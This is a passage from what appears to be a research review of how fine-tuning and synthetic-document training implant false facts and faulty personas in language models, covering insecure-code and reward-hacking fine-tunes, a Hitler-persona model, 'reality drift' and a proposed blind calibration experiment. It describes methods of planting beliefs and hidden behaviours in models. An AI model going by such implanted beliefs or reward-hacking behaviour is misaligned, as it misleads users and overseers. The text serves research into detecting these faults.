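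The open questions were marked by exact match, which accepts only replies that match a listed answer. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the model had got right before the fine-tuning and wrong after it. In 77.3 per cent of cases, the problem was the format or length of the reply. In one example, the model began with the right answer and then added an explanation, much as the medical answers in its training did. If the sample is typical, about 16 of the 21 points lost on TriviaQA came from format or length rather than a failure to recall the answer.

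Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 270 of the 300 answers (90 per cent). Format or length caused only 232 of the failures, so the examples must also have recovered at least 38 of the other 68. Some of those 68 were acceptable answers that exact match had rejected, so we can't tell how many were failures of recall. In most cases the fact was clearly still stored. For the 30 answers that weren't recovered, the fact may be lost or may need a stronger cue.

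The pattern varied between models. Qwen2.5-7B kept its MMLU score but fell from 64.75 to 49.03 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. TruthfulQA also supplies the possible answers, so the ability to recognize correct answers can suffer too.

The study is only partly useful for checking the signs of noisy retrieval, because most of its errors were not retrieval errors. A more informative test would be to sample the model many times on each question where it now names the wrong thing. If access to the fact is damaged, the right answer should still appear in some of the samples.

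### Training towards a fault without getting a consistent one

Graham and colleagues found that a model trained towards a fault can show it inconsistently. They put their 175 questions to fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, including one trained on replies that contained code with security holes but never mentioned them. That version's answers had an average entropy of 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 effective answers per question, compared with 0.06 nats for the standard models. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible descriptions of itself, whereas GPT-4.1 took the same position every time.

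General damage from fine-tuning could explain some of this inconsistency. The insecure-code model scored 78 per cent on school arithmetic problems, 16 points below GPT-4.1, and a model trained on reward hacking lost 20 points. These were also the two most inconsistent models. But other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves with no loss in arithmetic. When Graham and colleagues added written reasoning to the insecure-code training data, the model scored 93 per cent, almost matching GPT-4.1, but its entropy was still about 0.62, only 0.27 lower than without the reasoning. Most of the inconsistency therefore remained after arithmetic recovered, although one arithmetic test can't rule out damage to other abilities.

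Another of the models was trained on harmless-looking personal details that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked who it was, it often said it was Hitler. It was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?", so a strong association explains its answers better than a false belief about itself. Telling the two apart required a question with similar words but a different right answer.

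The narrowness of the training data may matter more than the fault it contains. Two other models had trained on politically slanted economics answers, and mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data made them as consistent as the original model. Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials. Slocum and colleagues also mixed in ordinary text, and their documents stated the false fact outright, whereas nothing in the insecure code specified what the model should say about itself. Either difference might explain why implanted facts tend to be steadier than these personas.

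### How artificial errors differ from natural ones

A model usually learns a natural falsehood from scattered texts that compete with correct ones throughout training, whereas it learns an implanted one from thousands of documents that all agree, after it has learned nearly everything else. Most implanted falsehoods also have to displace a truth the model already stores, which a natural falsehood may never have had to do. The invented events dated after the end of the training data are probably the closest match to natural falsehoods here, because the model has no stored truth about them to displace.

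The concentrated training has other effects. Slocum and colleagues found that models brought up the implanted topic in answers to loosely related questions, and often named it when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. Mixing in web text reduced the first problem, as did starting each document with a tag that the model wasn't trained to produce.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found a more serious side effect, which they call reality drift. They trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents describing hidden behaviours, then asked it whether unrelated things were real. The model's average probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3 to 53 per cent, and for Harry Potter it rose from 1 to 55 per cent. A tag like the one Slocum and colleagues used roughly halved the drift. A wrong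 answer from such a model may come from this general confusion rather than from the falsehood the researchers meant to implant.

The drift seems to depend on when the training happens. Nutter and colleagues also trained the original model, from before its developer made it into a chat assistant, and added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. In a test with five false facts, this method implanted them somewhat less strongly, scoring 82 instead of 93, but avoided 73 per cent of the drift on made-up things and 94 per cent of the loss in ability. Errors implanted this way should be a better stand-in for natural ones.

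*What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training also weakens the general distinction between true and false statements. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the probe's average scores for true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue barely changed the gap, but training on correct mathematics reduced it to 0.75, so an abrupt change of subject may cause much of the drop.

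Calibration also requires measuring how often a test gives the wrong cause. Researchers could make many copies of one model and train some on documents that say Tanzania's capital is Arusha, some simply to reply "Arusha" when asked for the capital, and some on an unrelated task until they often get the capital wrong. They would leave other copies untouched to measure how often the test finds a fault that nobody introduced. A second team, not told which copies were which, would then diagnose each one from its answers.
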